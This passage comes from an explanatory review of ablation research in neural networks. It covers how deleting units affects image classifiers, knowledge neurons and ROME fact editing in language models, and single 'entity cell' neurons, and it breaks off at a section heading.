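An image classifier assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "bedroom". By 2018, researchers had found many units in these networks that respond mainly to one recognisable thing, such as dog heads, bicycle wheels or beds. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) deleted units to test whether networks depend most on these easily interpreted ones. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, they reported almost no relationship between how selective a unit was and how much accuracy fell when it was deleted. Later experiments confirmed the result for overall accuracy but found a different pattern for individual classes.

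The researchers used three networks: a fully connected one that read handwritten digits from MNIST, an 11-layer convolutional one that sorted the small photographs of CIFAR-10 into ten classes, and a 50-layer one for the much larger ImageNet collection. They deleted single units in the MNIST network and whole feature maps in the other two by setting their activations to zero. On CIFAR-10, setting activations to their average instead did more damage, possibly because these units output zero whenever their input is negative, which makes zero a more common value for them than the average.

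### Networks that memorise are easier to damage

Morcos and colleagues also wanted to know why some networks do well on new pictures while others memorise their training examples. To force memorisation, they shuffled the labels of some of the training pictures, so that a photograph of a cat might be labelled "truck". They then deleted units in ten random orders. They measured accuracy on the training pictures, because a network cannot generalise from random labels.

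Networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy faster on all three datasets, although accuracy did not always fall faster with more shuffling. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, these networks were also more sensitive to random noise added to all units at once.

Morcos and colleagues suggest that memorising uses more of a network's capacity, so that a random unit is more likely to matter. A smaller gap between the scores of the right answer and the next-highest answer could also make accuracy fall sooner, and accuracy curves cannot distinguish these explanations.

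The researchers found a similar pattern in networks trained on correct labels. They trained 200 networks of the same design on CIFAR-10, and the five that generalised best lost less accuracy when units were deleted than the five that generalised worst. They also trained 192 models with 96 combinations of training settings and measured the area under each cumulative ablation curve, which is larger when accuracy falls more slowly. Across these models, the area had a rank correlation of 0.914 with accuracy on new pictures.

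The researchers drew 48 of the 96 combinations at random and chose the one with the largest area. This method picked the best of the 48 13% of the time and one of the best five 83% of the time, compared with 2% and 10% for a random choice. Robustness to deletion is therefore a good sign of generalisation on this dataset. The correlation does not show that one causes the other, since the training settings could affect both.

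### Selectivity and the cost of deletion

To measure how strongly a unit prefers one class, Morcos and colleagues used an index borrowed from neuroscience:

selectivity = (μₘₐₓ − μᵣₑₛₜ) / (μₘₐₓ + μᵣₑₛₜ)

Here μₘₐₓ is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μᵣₑₛₜ is its average over all the other classes. A unit that averages 6 on cats and 2 on everything else scores (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5. The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one.

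They then deleted units one at a time and recorded how much the network's error on test pictures grew. On MNIST, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the increase in error after its deletion was only 0.095, and deleting many of the highly selective units made little difference. On CIFAR-10 the correlation was −0.428, so deleting the more selective feature maps tended to increase error less. Early layers accounted for most of this negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. Depth may explain part of the correlation, because in these networks selectivity rose with depth while the increase in error from deletion fell.

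A known weakness of the index is that units with a little information about every class score low. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with mutual information, which also detects units informative about several classes, but it too was generally a poor predictor of a unit's importance. *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion* (Morcos and Barrett, 2018) summarised the finding for a general audience, saying that "cat neurons" are no more important than neurons with confusing responses.

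### What an average over 365 classes hides

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the experiment but measured accuracy for each class separately. One of their networks was AlexNet, an early convolutional design, trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. One unit in its fifth layer responded to beds. Deleting it lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15.

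The test set had 200 pictures per class, 73,000 in all, so a fall of 0.2 points is a net loss of about 146 correct answers. Youth hostels account for 46 of these and bedrooms for 30, so two of the 365 classes contribute about half of the total (approximate because the percentages are rounded). Even if a deletion wiped out a class that the network had recognised half the time, overall accuracy would fall by only 50/365, or 0.14 points. With ten classes instead of 365, it would fall by 5 points.

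Other units behaved like the bed unit. Deleting a single unit never lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point, but for more than half the units in the fifth layer, it lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. Deleting a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. Zhou and colleagues also looked for the units that mattered most to each class and deleted them one after another. On average, removing five of these units lowered accuracy on the class by 28 points, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing the same number of randomly chosen units made almost no difference.

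These results are compatible with those of Morcos and colleagues. In AlexNet too, deleting the more selective units reduced overall accuracy less, but it did more damage to the worst-hit class. Suppose that deleting a selective unit lowers accuracy on one class by 30 points, while deleting an unselective unit lowers accuracy on 100 classes by one point each. Overall accuracy falls by 0.08 points for the selective unit and 0.27 for the unselective one, so the unselective unit matters more to overall accuracy even though it does much less damage to any single class.

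Looking for the worst-hit class among 365 will turn up some large losses by chance. To control for this, Zhou and colleagues also deleted random directions and measured the loss in the worst-hit class in the same way. These losses were smaller than those from deleting single units, so units specialise more than arbitrary directions.

A unit's selectivity is still an unreliable guide to which class will lose the most accuracy when the unit is removed. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier on three copies of the network to predict that class from the unit's selectivity for each class, and tested it on two others. It was right for only 38% of units, though that is far better than chance.

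### Dropout and batch normalisation

Dropout, a common training technique, affects how much a network relies on single units by setting a random fraction of activations to zero at each training step. Morcos and colleagues argue that it trains a network to withstand deletion only up to the fraction used in training, because a memorising network can withstand that much by storing a few copies of each piece of information, and training does not push it to store more.

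Suppose a network keeps three copies of each item in separate units. When a random fraction f of the units is missing, the chance of losing all three copies of an item is about f³. With a dropout fraction of 0.2, this is 0.8%, so a fourth copy would hardly improve performance during training. Deleting half the units after training would lose 12.5% of the items, and deleting 80% would lose 51%.

The researchers tested the argument by training networks on MNIST with dropout fractions of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. All the networks lost little accuracy until the fraction of units deleted reached their dropout fraction. Beyond that point, networks trained on random labels declined much faster than those trained on true labels. The networks trained on true labels were about equally robust at all three settings, so their resistance to heavier deletion probably did not come from dropout.

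Batch normalisation rescales each unit's activations during training to have a standard average and spread across a batch of examples. On CIFAR-10, networks trained with it withstood the deletion of units consistently better than networks trained without it. Their feature maps were also less selective, although each carried more information about the classes overall.

In the scene network of Zhou and colleagues, both techniques reduced the damage that deleting one unit could do to a single class, and dropout reduced it more. Applying dropout to half the feature maps in the fifth layer spread the information about each class across that layer, but lowered accuracy by 2%. It also partly moved the specialisation to the fourth layer, which had no dropout and whose units became more important to particular classes.

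### Deleting units in pairs

If two units can replace each other, deleting only one may do little harm. Meyes, Lu and colleagues looked for such cases in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) by removing pairs of units from a very small network. The network had hidden layers of 20 and 10 units and classified 94.6% of the MNIST test digits correctly.

The effect of deleting a single unit varied widely in a network of this size. Removing one unit from the first layer lowered accuracy by 44.5 points and made the network misclassify most 1s, 4s, 7s and 9s. Removing another lowered accuracy by 11.6 points, mostly through errors on the digit 1, while four of the 20 units had little effect when removed. Some deletions improved accuracy on a class. One lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.7.

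Deleting some pairs of units harmed performance more than the two single deletions combined. For one pair, the network misclassified more than half of all 6s only when both units were missing. Meyes and colleagues interpret this as redundancy, in which each unit represents the necessary features well enough to compensate for the loss of the other. But they describe the effect for selected pairs, not as an average over all 190 possible pairs.

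The two units in such a pair need not represent the same feature. Suppose the correct digit leads by 5 logits, and two units with different functions each contribute 3 to that lead. Removing one unit still leaves a lead of 2. Removing both puts the correct digit 1 logit behind, so the network makes a mistake that neither single deletion would cause. The pairwise result therefore doesn't show why the network can do without either unit alone.

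The opposite pattern, a combined effect smaller than the sum of the separate effects, can also be misread. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) examined Geneformer, a model of gene activity in cells. Removing two features of the same biological pathway had only 0.74 times the sum of their separate effects, and removing three had 0.59 times the sum. The paper also calls this redundancy. But if two components were perfect spares for each other, removing either one alone would have no effect, so the effect of removing both would be larger than the sum. A smaller effect can arise when the output needs both components, because removing either one is enough to disrupt it.

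Meyes and colleagues also damaged VGG-19, a much larger network trained on ImageNet, and then retrained it. After they removed a quarter of the filters (feature maps) in one of its two most important layers, one pass through the training data brought accuracy back to within one point of the original. They repeated the damage and retraining until about 80% of the layer's filters were gone, and the network still recovered to within 4 points. This recovery shows that the remaining filters can learn the task, but not that they already held the lost knowledge, because the network was learning from the training pictures again.

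### Training selectivity up or down

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, argue that deleting units is a poor way to test whether selectivity is useful. Because the rest of the network learned its task with the deleted unit in place, removing that unit may harm performance even if the network could have learned equally well without any unit of that kind. Deletion may also make an important property seem unimportant if several units share it.

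They therefore changed selectivity during training. To the usual measure of error they added a term based on the average selectivity index of the units:

loss = classification error − α × average selectivity

Training lowers the loss, so a positive α encourages selective units and a negative α discourages them. Leavitt and Morcos left out the output layer, whose units must be selective because each one stands for a class. They trained 20 networks at each setting.

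In a ResNet18 network trained on a reduced version of ImageNet, lowering average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised test accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%. At a selectivity of 0.12, accuracy returned to about its original level, and it fell with further reductions. A smaller network trained on CIFAR-10 gained no accuracy from lower selectivity, but lost only about 2 percentage points when selectivity fell almost to zero.

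Encouraging selectivity did much more harm. Even the weakest setting lowered accuracy in ResNet18, and the strong setting α = 5 reduced it to about 25%. Leavitt and Morcos noticed that this training left many units permanently silent on CIFAR-10, which could have explained the loss. They repeated the experiment with an activation function that prevents silent units, and accuracy still fell sharply.

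A network could satisfy the penalty on selectivity by shifting selectivity from single units to weighted combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos searched for the combinations with the highest selectivity and found that this maximum also fell, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it barely changed. Close to the output, weighted combinations may therefore have still carried information about single classes, even though single units showed less of it.

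The experiment shows that these networks ordinarily develop more class selectivity than they need. A trained network can still depend on a unit that different training would have made unnecessary, so the result is consistent with the finding about the bed unit. The experiment also concerns only selectivity for classes, while many interpretable units detect parts or textures. A wheel detector that responds to cars, buses and bicycles may have a low class selectivity index. Leavitt and Morcos cite a 2018 study by Ukita in which deleting units selective for edge orientation did more harm than deleting less selective ones. They also cite Amjad and colleagues, who confirmed the original result when they deleted single units but, when they deleted many cumulatively, found signs that selectivity is beneficial.

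In a later position paper, *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos warn against explaining a unit by the picture that activates it most. Their example is a unit that responds to random visual noise. A search for such a picture may produce a plain grey square, which looks nothing like the noisy images that normally activate the unit.

### How much of the last layer is spare

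In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) asked how many units a network could lose if a new classifier were trained on those that remained. They took networks trained on ImageNet and kept a random subset of the units in the layer before the output. For each subset, they trained a linear classifier on a new task, keeping the rest of the network fixed. A linear classifier scores each class with a weighted sum of the units' activations.

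The table gives the share of units that could be discarded while keeping at least 90% of the full layer's accuracy. ViT S-16 is a transformer that processes images, and the other three are convolutional networks.

| Network | Units in the layer | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | Pets (37 classes) | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | Flowers (102 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT S-16 | 384 | 70% | 80% | 50% | 50% |
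| ResNet18 | 512 | 80% | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 90% | 90% | 50% | 20% |
| VGG16 | 4,096 | 95% | 95% | 80% | 80% |

The same layer of ResNet50 can thus lose 90% of its units for one task and only 20% for another. Nanda and colleagues suggest that tasks with more classes need more units. When they trained versions of ResNet50 with a narrower final layer, a smaller share of that layer's units could be removed. A version with only eight units in the layer needed about 90% of them.

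Different random subsets of the same size performed almost equally well. Subsets with more than about 20% of ResNet50's units did about as well as the same number of principal components, the directions that capture the most variation in the layer's activations. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) similarly reports that in wide networks, a large enough random subset of the last hidden layer's units could reconstruct the whole layer almost perfectly, with errors that resembled independent noise.

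Nanda and colleagues trained a new classifier for each subset of units, so their figures measure how much usable information the subset retains, not how well the original network would work without the other units. This may explain why varying dropout strength from 0.1 to 0.8 had almost no effect on the share of units that were spare. Zhou and colleagues, who did not retrain after deletion, found that dropout greatly reduced the damage to single classes.

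Even with a new classifier, accuracy fell much more for some classes than for others as Nanda and colleagues discarded more units.

### Choosing units by other measures

Recent studies have looked for important units using criteria other than class selectivity. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) searched vision models for circuits, groups of connected units that together represent a visual concept. In transformer models, deleting the circuits it found lowered accuracy by 33.85 points, while deleting the same number of random units lowered it by 0.81. These networks can evidently lose many random units with little effect on accuracy, yet still depend heavily on particular groups.

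*Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) ranked units by the size of their weights. Removing the top 10% from ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 10%, which is chance level, and 20 passes of retraining did not restore it. Networks that lost units from any other weight range recovered. Morcos and colleagues had found that weight size is largely unrelated to selectivity, so this result is consistent with theirs. Some units matter much more than others, but class selectivity does not identify them.

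The failure to recover is harder to interpret. Networks with fewer units than these can learn CIFAR-10 from scratch, so a lack of remaining capacity probably isn't the reason. Removing the largest weights may instead have left the network in a state that further training could not improve.

Work on sound suggests that deleting neurons also affects classes unevenly in audio models. In *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026), deleting 26 neurons that an audio model shared between classical music and jazz improved its recognition of country and pop. On a set of emotional speech recordings, deleting class-specific neurons lowered accuracy mainly for anger and happiness.

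How robust a network appears also depends on the order in which its neurons are deleted. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), researchers trained small networks on modular addition (adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by 31). Some networks spread the computation evenly over their neurons, while others concentrated it in a few. The evenly spread networks better tolerated both random deletion and deletion of the neuron whose loss did the most damage at each step. But when the nearly unused neurons were deleted first, the concentrated networks kept accuracy above 90% until they had lost 62% of their neurons, compared with 20% for the evenly spread ones.

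## Knowledge neurons: can a fact in a language model be traced to a few neurons?

Losing one unit can ruin an image classifier's performance on one of its classes. A language model learns far more separate facts than a classifier has classes, such as that Dublin is the capital of Ireland. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) reported that about four neurons, which they called "knowledge neurons", express each such fact in BERT, an early transformer from Google. Later researchers agree that a few neurons can influence the answer to a factual question, but several doubt that those neurons store the fact.

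### How the method picks neurons

BERT fills in missing words, using the text on both sides of the gap. The version in this study has 12 layers with 3,072 MLP neurons each, or 36,864 in all. Dai and colleagues gave it sentences such as "The capital of Ireland is ___" and scored every neuron at the position of the gap:

score = a ∫₀¹ P′(ta) dt

Here a is the neuron's normal activation, P(x) is the probability of the right answer when the neuron's activation is x, and P′ is the slope of P. As t goes from 0 to 1, the activation rises from zero to its normal value, and the integral adds up the changes in probability. This technique is called integrated gradients, and the researchers approximated the integral with 20 steps.

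Only one neuron changes in this definition, so the integral equals P(a) − P(0), the drop in probability when that neuron alone is set to zero. If the right answer has a probability of 0.60 normally and 0.45 without the neuron, the score is 0.15. The score therefore has the same weakness as a single ablation. If two neurons can fully replace each other, both score zero.

A high-scoring neuron might respond to the grammar of one sentence rather than to the fact. To filter out such neurons, the researchers used an average of 8.6 phrasings for each of 27,738 facts, which covered 34 relations such as "capital of" and "place of birth". For each phrasing, they selected the neurons that scored more than a fifth of the highest score. They then kept only the neurons selected for more than 70% of a fact's phrasings, and adjusted the 70% threshold for each relation until each fact had two to five neurons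 on average.

The final average was 4.13 neurons per fact. The researchers tuned the threshold to give a number in that range, so the average doesn't measure how many neurons a fact needs. Two facts with the same relation, such as two facts about capitals, shared 1.23 knowledge neurons on average, while two facts with different relations shared only 0.09. When the researchers picked the most active neurons instead, the overlaps were 2.85 and 1.92. The scoring method therefore finds neurons that are fairly specific to a relation and partly specific to a fact.

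However, the filter cannot remove neurons that simply promote the answer word, since every phrasing of a fact has the same answer.

### Suppressing and amplifying them

Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29.03% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31.17%. Setting the most active neurons to zero instead lowered it by 1.47%, and doubling their activations also lowered it, by 1.27%. These are relative changes, so a 29% fall would take a probability of 0.50 to about 0.36. Most of the probability remained after the knowledge neurons were set to zero, which suggests that other neurons also contribute to the answer or that other layers make up for part of the loss.

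Dai and colleagues tried to erase whole relations to see whether the damage spread to other facts. For each of four relations, they zeroed the value vectors of the 20 neurons that appeared most often among the knowledge neurons for its facts.

| Relation erased | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Change in perplexity for other relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 1,450 | 2,996 | +1.1% |
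| Country of citizenship | 28.0 | 38.3 | +4.2% |
| Occupation | 2,279 | 5,202 | +4.3% |
| Place of work | 58 | 140 | +10.1% |

The damage was mostly limited to the chosen relation. But a perplexity of 1,450 means that BERT typically gave the right word a probability of only 1 in 1,450, so it had little knowledge of birthplaces to erase. Citizenship is a better test, and the typical probability of the right word there fell only from about 1 in 28 to 1 in 38.

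The researchers also tried to replace facts, ten for each relation. They subtracted the old answer's word vector from the value vectors of the fact's knowledge neurons and added eight times the new answer's word vector. BERT's answer changed in 48.5% of cases and became the intended one in 34.4%. The same change to random neurons produced these results in 4.7% and 0% of cases. Random neurons may be too easy a comparison, because many of them may have been nearly inactive on these prompts, so changing them had little effect.

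In text from the web, knowledge neurons had an average activation of 0.485 on passages that mentioned both the subject and the answer, with the answer blanked out, and 0.019 on passages that mentioned only the subject. In the subject-only passages, however, the blank replaced a random word, so some of the gap could come from the change in the word being predicted. Individual examples suggest that this is not the whole explanation. The neurons for Ireland's capital averaged 5.77 on a sentence that called Dublin the capital and 1.27 on one that called it an iconic destination, although "Dublin" was the missing word in both.

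### Causal tracing and the ROME edit

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) took the opposite approach to looking for facts in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They damaged the input and found which internal states could restore the answer. They called this causal tracing and applied it mainly to GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that reads text from left to right.

Causal tracing runs the model three times. In the first run, the model completes a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", and the researchers record all its internal states. In the second, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", which usually spoils the answer. In the third, they add the noise again but put back one of the recorded states. If "Seattle" becomes much more likely again, that state carried information the model needed.

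Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the state in layer 15 at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers look up properties of the subject while the model processes its name, and that attention later carries the result to the end of the sentence.

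When researchers trace MLP outputs, they usually restore several adjacent layers at once. Causal tracing therefore identifies a range of layers with thousands of neurons each, which is much less precise than a claim about four neurons.

To test whether the MLP weights store the fact, Meng and colleagues developed an editing method called ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing. It treats the second weight matrix of one MLP block, W, as a memory that turns a key into a value. The key k is the pattern of activations across the whole block at the last token of the subject's name. The researchers search for a value v that makes the model give a new answer but otherwise leaves its description of the subject alone. They then replace W with

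W′ = W + (v − Wk)uᵀ / (uᵀk), where u = C⁻¹k

The matrix C records how the neurons' activations vary together in Wikipedia text. Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v, so the subject now produces the new value. For another subject with key k₂, the output changes by v − Wk multiplied by uᵀk₂/(uᵀk). This ratio is small if the two keys overlap little after the adjustment by C.

The researchers tested the edits on 7,500 false statements, such as the claim that Pierre Curie worked in medicine. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model preferred the new answer to the true one, on both the original prompt and rephrased ones. The last column gives the percentage in which the model still preferred the true answer for similar subjects, whose answers should not change.

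| Edit to GPT-2 XL | Original prompt | Rephrased prompts | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Editing knowledge neurons, a method Dai and colleagues developed for BERT, hardly worked in GPT-2 XL. ROME worked far better, but its success doesn't support the idea that a few neurons hold a fact, because its key is a pattern over a whole block of neurons and its edit can change the value vector of every neuron in that block, in proportion to the neuron's entry in u. A fact stored this way would be distributed across neurons even if it were stored in a single layer.

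### Why a successful edit does not locate a fact

On average, ROME's edits generalised best in the middle layers, which Meng and colleagues took as support for their tracing results. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether tracing and editing also agreed for individual facts. The researchers traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and edited each fact at several layers. If tracing finds where the model stores a fact, editing should work best there.

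The tracing effect did not predict how well an edit would work. At layer 6, the usual place for a ROME edit in this model, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13. At most other layers, it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. Many facts traced to layers outside the range that researchers normally edit, but ROME could still change them.

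ROME works so well that this comparison has little variation to explain. Its average success score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last. Hase and colleagues therefore tried three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Even then, tracing explained at most 3.2% of the variation beyond what the choice of layer explained. The relationship was strongest when they edited the model to give the right answer despite noise in the subject's name, the condition most like tracing.

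One possible explanation is that an edit overrides the old fact instead of replacing it. Suppose the layers found by tracing add a total of 4 logits to "Seattle", and an edit makes another layer add 10 logits to "Paris" whenever the Space Needle comes up. The model now answers "Paris", although the contribution to "Seattle" is still there. Hase and colleagues similarly propose that many layers could store a given fact but only some happen to.

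Their result does not show that tracing is wrong, or that every fact is spread over every layer. Causal tracing measures which states carry the information when the model answers normally, while editing tests where changing the weights can change the answer. Similarly, if changing a knowledge neuron's value vector changes the answer, that neuron can affect the output, but the old fact may depend on other neurons as well, or instead.

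### Facts or word patterns?

*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied the knowledge-neuron method to grammar. It used 1,000 pairs of English sentences in which a word such as "this" or "those" has to agree with the noun after it, as in "those horses". In BERT, the method found one neuron shared by "this" and "that" and another shared by "these" and "those". It located singular and plural about as precisely as it located facts. Suppressing such neurons changed the probabilities of words but had only a limited effect on which word was more probable.

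A model could well store both facts and grammar in its MLP neurons, so this result alone does not refute the claim about facts. It does show that tracing something to two to five neurons is not evidence that it is a fact. Niu and colleagues also report that the neurons reflect superficial cues, such as how often words occur together.

Their other tests check whether an edit carries over to related statements. If an edit makes Rome the capital of Canada, the model should also complete "Rome is the capital of" with "Canada". If an edit changes what a dentist treats, it should apply to "tooth pain" as well as "toothache". Edits made with ROME failed both kinds of test. Meng and colleagues had already noted that their edits work in only one direction, so changing a fact in both directions takes two edits.

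Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP blocks store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge. Part of this disagreement is about the word "knowledge". A telephone directory sorted by name contains the information needed to find a number's owner, even though it is hard to search by number. For deletion experiments, the more useful finding is that what people regard as one fact may be several associations in the model. Deleting the neurons for one phrasing or direction could leave the others working, which would make the fact seem more robust than any of its associations.

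### Several neurons for one fact

A fact can survive the deletion of a neuron that holds all of it if another neuron holds it too. Yuheng Chen and colleagues (2024) reported such cases in *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* and called the neurons "degenerate", a term from biology for different parts that can do the same job. Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026) write in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* that each of these neurons carries the same fact, so the others can still recover it when one is deleted.

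If any one of three neurons is enough to produce "Dublin", all three score zero and the search misses them. Deleting neurons one at a time also can't distinguish these three local copies from a fact spread thinly over thousands of neurons. Distinguishing them requires deleting neurons in groups.

The scores also depend on the prompt and the language. *One Mind, Many Tongues* (2024) estimates how uncertain each neuron's score is across queries and languages, and adapts the threshold for selecting neurons. This makes the selection less dependent on a single wording, but the method still ranks neurons by their influence.

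Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Fact Finding*, tried to explain how neurons look up a fact rather than rank the neurons. They studied how the language model Pythia 2.8B gets from the names of about 1,500 athletes to the sports they play. They narrowed the lookup down to five early MLP layers with about 50,000 neurons, but could not break it into understandable steps. They suggested that pure memorisation may not have meaningful intermediate steps. Their failure on one kind of fact does not prove that single neurons never have a clear role, and other researchers have since found neurons tied to one person or place.

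### Tests from 2026

In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) repeated the search for knowledge neurons in the last MLP block of GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters). He ranked the block's 3,072 neurons on 20 factual prompts and kept the top 20 for each. Eight neurons each made the top 20 for between 16 and 19 of the prompts, although neurons that stored particular facts should have differed between, for example, a prompt about Paris and one about Jupiter. All eight were among 27 neurons that Balogh describes as having general roles, such as steering the output towards common words like "the" and "in".

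Setting each prompt's top 20 neurons to zero raised the probability of the right answer by 8.0 percentage points on average. It rose for 17 prompts, barely changed for two and fell for one. Balogh argues that these neurons route information and that the facts reach this block through the residual stream, mostly from attention. He also copied the activations of the top 20 neurons from one country's prompt into another's, to test whether this would transfer the first country's capital. It did not in any of five attempts, and that capital's probability changed by less than 0.02 points. He calls this test illustrative because it is so small.

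These results conflict with those of Dai and colleagues, who found that facts with different relations shared almost no neurons and that suppressing the neurons caused a consistent loss. The models may explain the difference, since BERT reads in both directions and GPT-2 does not. Balogh leaves open whether the neurons in BERT store facts. His experiment is good evidence that a high score can pick out neurons with a general function. But it covers only the final block, and causal tracing in GPT-2 XL pointed to the middle layers, so it is weak evidence about where GPT-2 stores its facts.

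Veloso and Schütze (2026), in *GKnow*, tested whether deleting neurons can remove a model's gender stereotypes but spare its knowledge of words whose meaning includes gender. Some of their prompts test for stereotypes, for example by asking for the gender of "the nurturing person". Others depend on the meaning of a word, as when "she" refers back to "the woman". They used integrated gradients to find the neurons that contributed most to stereotyped answers in Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-7B, and set the top 10 or 50 to zero. They used 6,992 of the 91,490 prompts in their benchmark, with separate prompts for finding the neurons and for testing the result.

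| Neurons deleted in Llama-3.1-8B | Probability of the stereotyped answer | Probability of the correct factual answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.7% | 91.5% |
| 10 | 63.6% | 90.1% |
| 50 | 47.0% | 79.9% |

Deleting 50 neurons reduced stereotyped answers by about 21 points and correct factual ones by about 12, so the neurons are only partly specific to stereotypes. On the factual prompts, the intact model had always preferred the expected answer. After the deletion, it preferred the opposite gender on 5.5% of them and a neutral word on 5.0%. Veloso and Schütze warn that someone who tested only for stereotypes would consider this deletion a success and miss the loss of factual knowledge.

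Kadir and colleagues compared two ways of choosing the most important neuron. They gave five language models a record containing a website's name and its IP address (its numerical address on the internet), and asked for one of the two. The answer was already in the prompt, so the study tested copying rather than recall of stored facts. They also used "neuron" to mean a single dimension of an attention head's output, not an MLP neuron.

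The researchers ranked neurons in two ways. The first ranking was based on how much the correct answer's log-probability fell when they set a neuron to zero, using 120 examples. The second was based on how well a neuron's activation distinguished these questions from ordinary ones. The same neuron came first in both rankings in only one of the five models. In three others, the top neurons were different but in the same attention head, and in the fifth they were in different heads.

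The researchers then built detectors that used either the neuron with the largest effect or a small set of whole heads to recognise when a model was retrieving a network address. They tested these on examples from the original source and on 1,000 new ones, half network records from another source and half trivia questions. The table gives each detector's AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen network example above a randomly chosen example of another kind. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

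| Model | Top neuron in the two rankings | One neuron, original source | One neuron, new examples | Whole heads, new examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | Same neuron | 1.000 | 0.535 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3-8B | Same head only | 0.665 | 0.422 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Different heads | 1.000 | 0.285 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Same head only | 1.000 | 0.866 | 0.995 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | Same head only | 0.969 | 0.463 | 0.971 |

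The two rankings can disagree without either being wrong, because a neuron can affect the answer without reliably indicating the question type. Kadir and colleagues suggest that several neurons may carry overlapping versions of the same signal, as in Chen's degenerate neurons, but they did not test this by deleting neurons in groups. Even in Qwen3.5-4B, where both rankings selected the same neuron, its detector was perfect on the original source but did little better than guessing on the new examples.

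## Entity cells: single neurons tied to one person or place

Dai and colleagues looked for the neurons behind a single fact, such as Ireland's capital, by rewording that fact several ways. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) kept the subject the same and varied what the prompt mentioned about it. They were looking for one MLP neuron for each subject, such as Barack Obama or Paris, that a language model uses whenever that subject comes up, whatever the question. They call such a neuron an "entity cell", after the "grandmother cell" of neuroscience, a hypothetical brain cell that responds to one particular person. Their best evidence comes from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, which has about 530,000 MLP neurons. Interfering with one of these neurons made the model much worse at recalling facts about Obama but hardly affected its recall of facts about Donald Trump.

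### How the search picks a neuron

The researchers took 200 popular entities from PopQA, a collection of questions built from the Wikidata database. They were 82 places, 48 people, 6 organisations and 64 other entries, mostly films and television series. For each entity, the researchers gave the model two prompts of the form "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and recorded the activation of every MLP neuron at the last token of the name.

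Some neurons are more active than others on any text. To allow for this, the researchers subtracted each neuron's average activation on 399 general prompts and divided by its standard deviation on those prompts. The result, z, measures how unusual the activation is for that neuron. They then gave each neuron a stability score:

S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z + ε)

The mean and standard deviation cover the prompts about one entity, and ε, set to one millionth, prevents division by zero. The neuron with the highest score becomes the candidate entity cell.

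With only two prompts, a neuron can get a high score by coincidence. A neuron with z-values of 20 and 24 has a mean of 22 and a standard deviation of 2, so it scores 242. One with values of 2.00 and 2.02 is far less active but scores about 404, because its two values are almost equal. Yona and colleagues acknowledge that using two prompts can make the result unstable for individual entities. The score also does not measure whether a neuron affects the model's answers, which they tested separately.

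In Qwen2.5-7B, the top neuron for 99% of the entities was in the first six of the model's 28 layers (layers 0 to 5). The two exceptions were "Power" and "Saw", titles that are also ordinary words. Yona and colleagues ranked the neurons of all 28 layers together, so they treat this concentration in the early layers as a discovery about the model.

However, the score itself may favour early layers, where attention has brought in little information from the words before the name. A neuron's activation at "Trump" will therefore differ little between "the origin of" and "the role of", and smaller differences give a higher score. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the neurons selected using the same score in four models from other families were generally deeper and more widely spread.

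### Reversing a neuron is different from deleting it

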